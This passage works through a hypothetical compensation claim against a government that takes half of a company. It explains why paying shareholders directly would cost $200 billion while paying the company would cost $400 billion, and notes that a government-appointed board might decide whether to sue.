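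The amount the government would owe depends on whether the claim belongs to the shareholders or the company. Paying the example company's existing shareholders directly would cost the government $200 billion. If the company owned the claim, $200 billion would be too little, because the government would own half of the company receiving it. The company would be worth $600 billion after the payment, and the original shareholders' half would be worth $300 billion, which is $100 billion less than their shares were worth before. The government would have to pay the company $400 billion, the full market price of a billion new shares at $400 each. The board would normally decide whether to sue for that money, and by then the board might consist entirely of the government's nominees.
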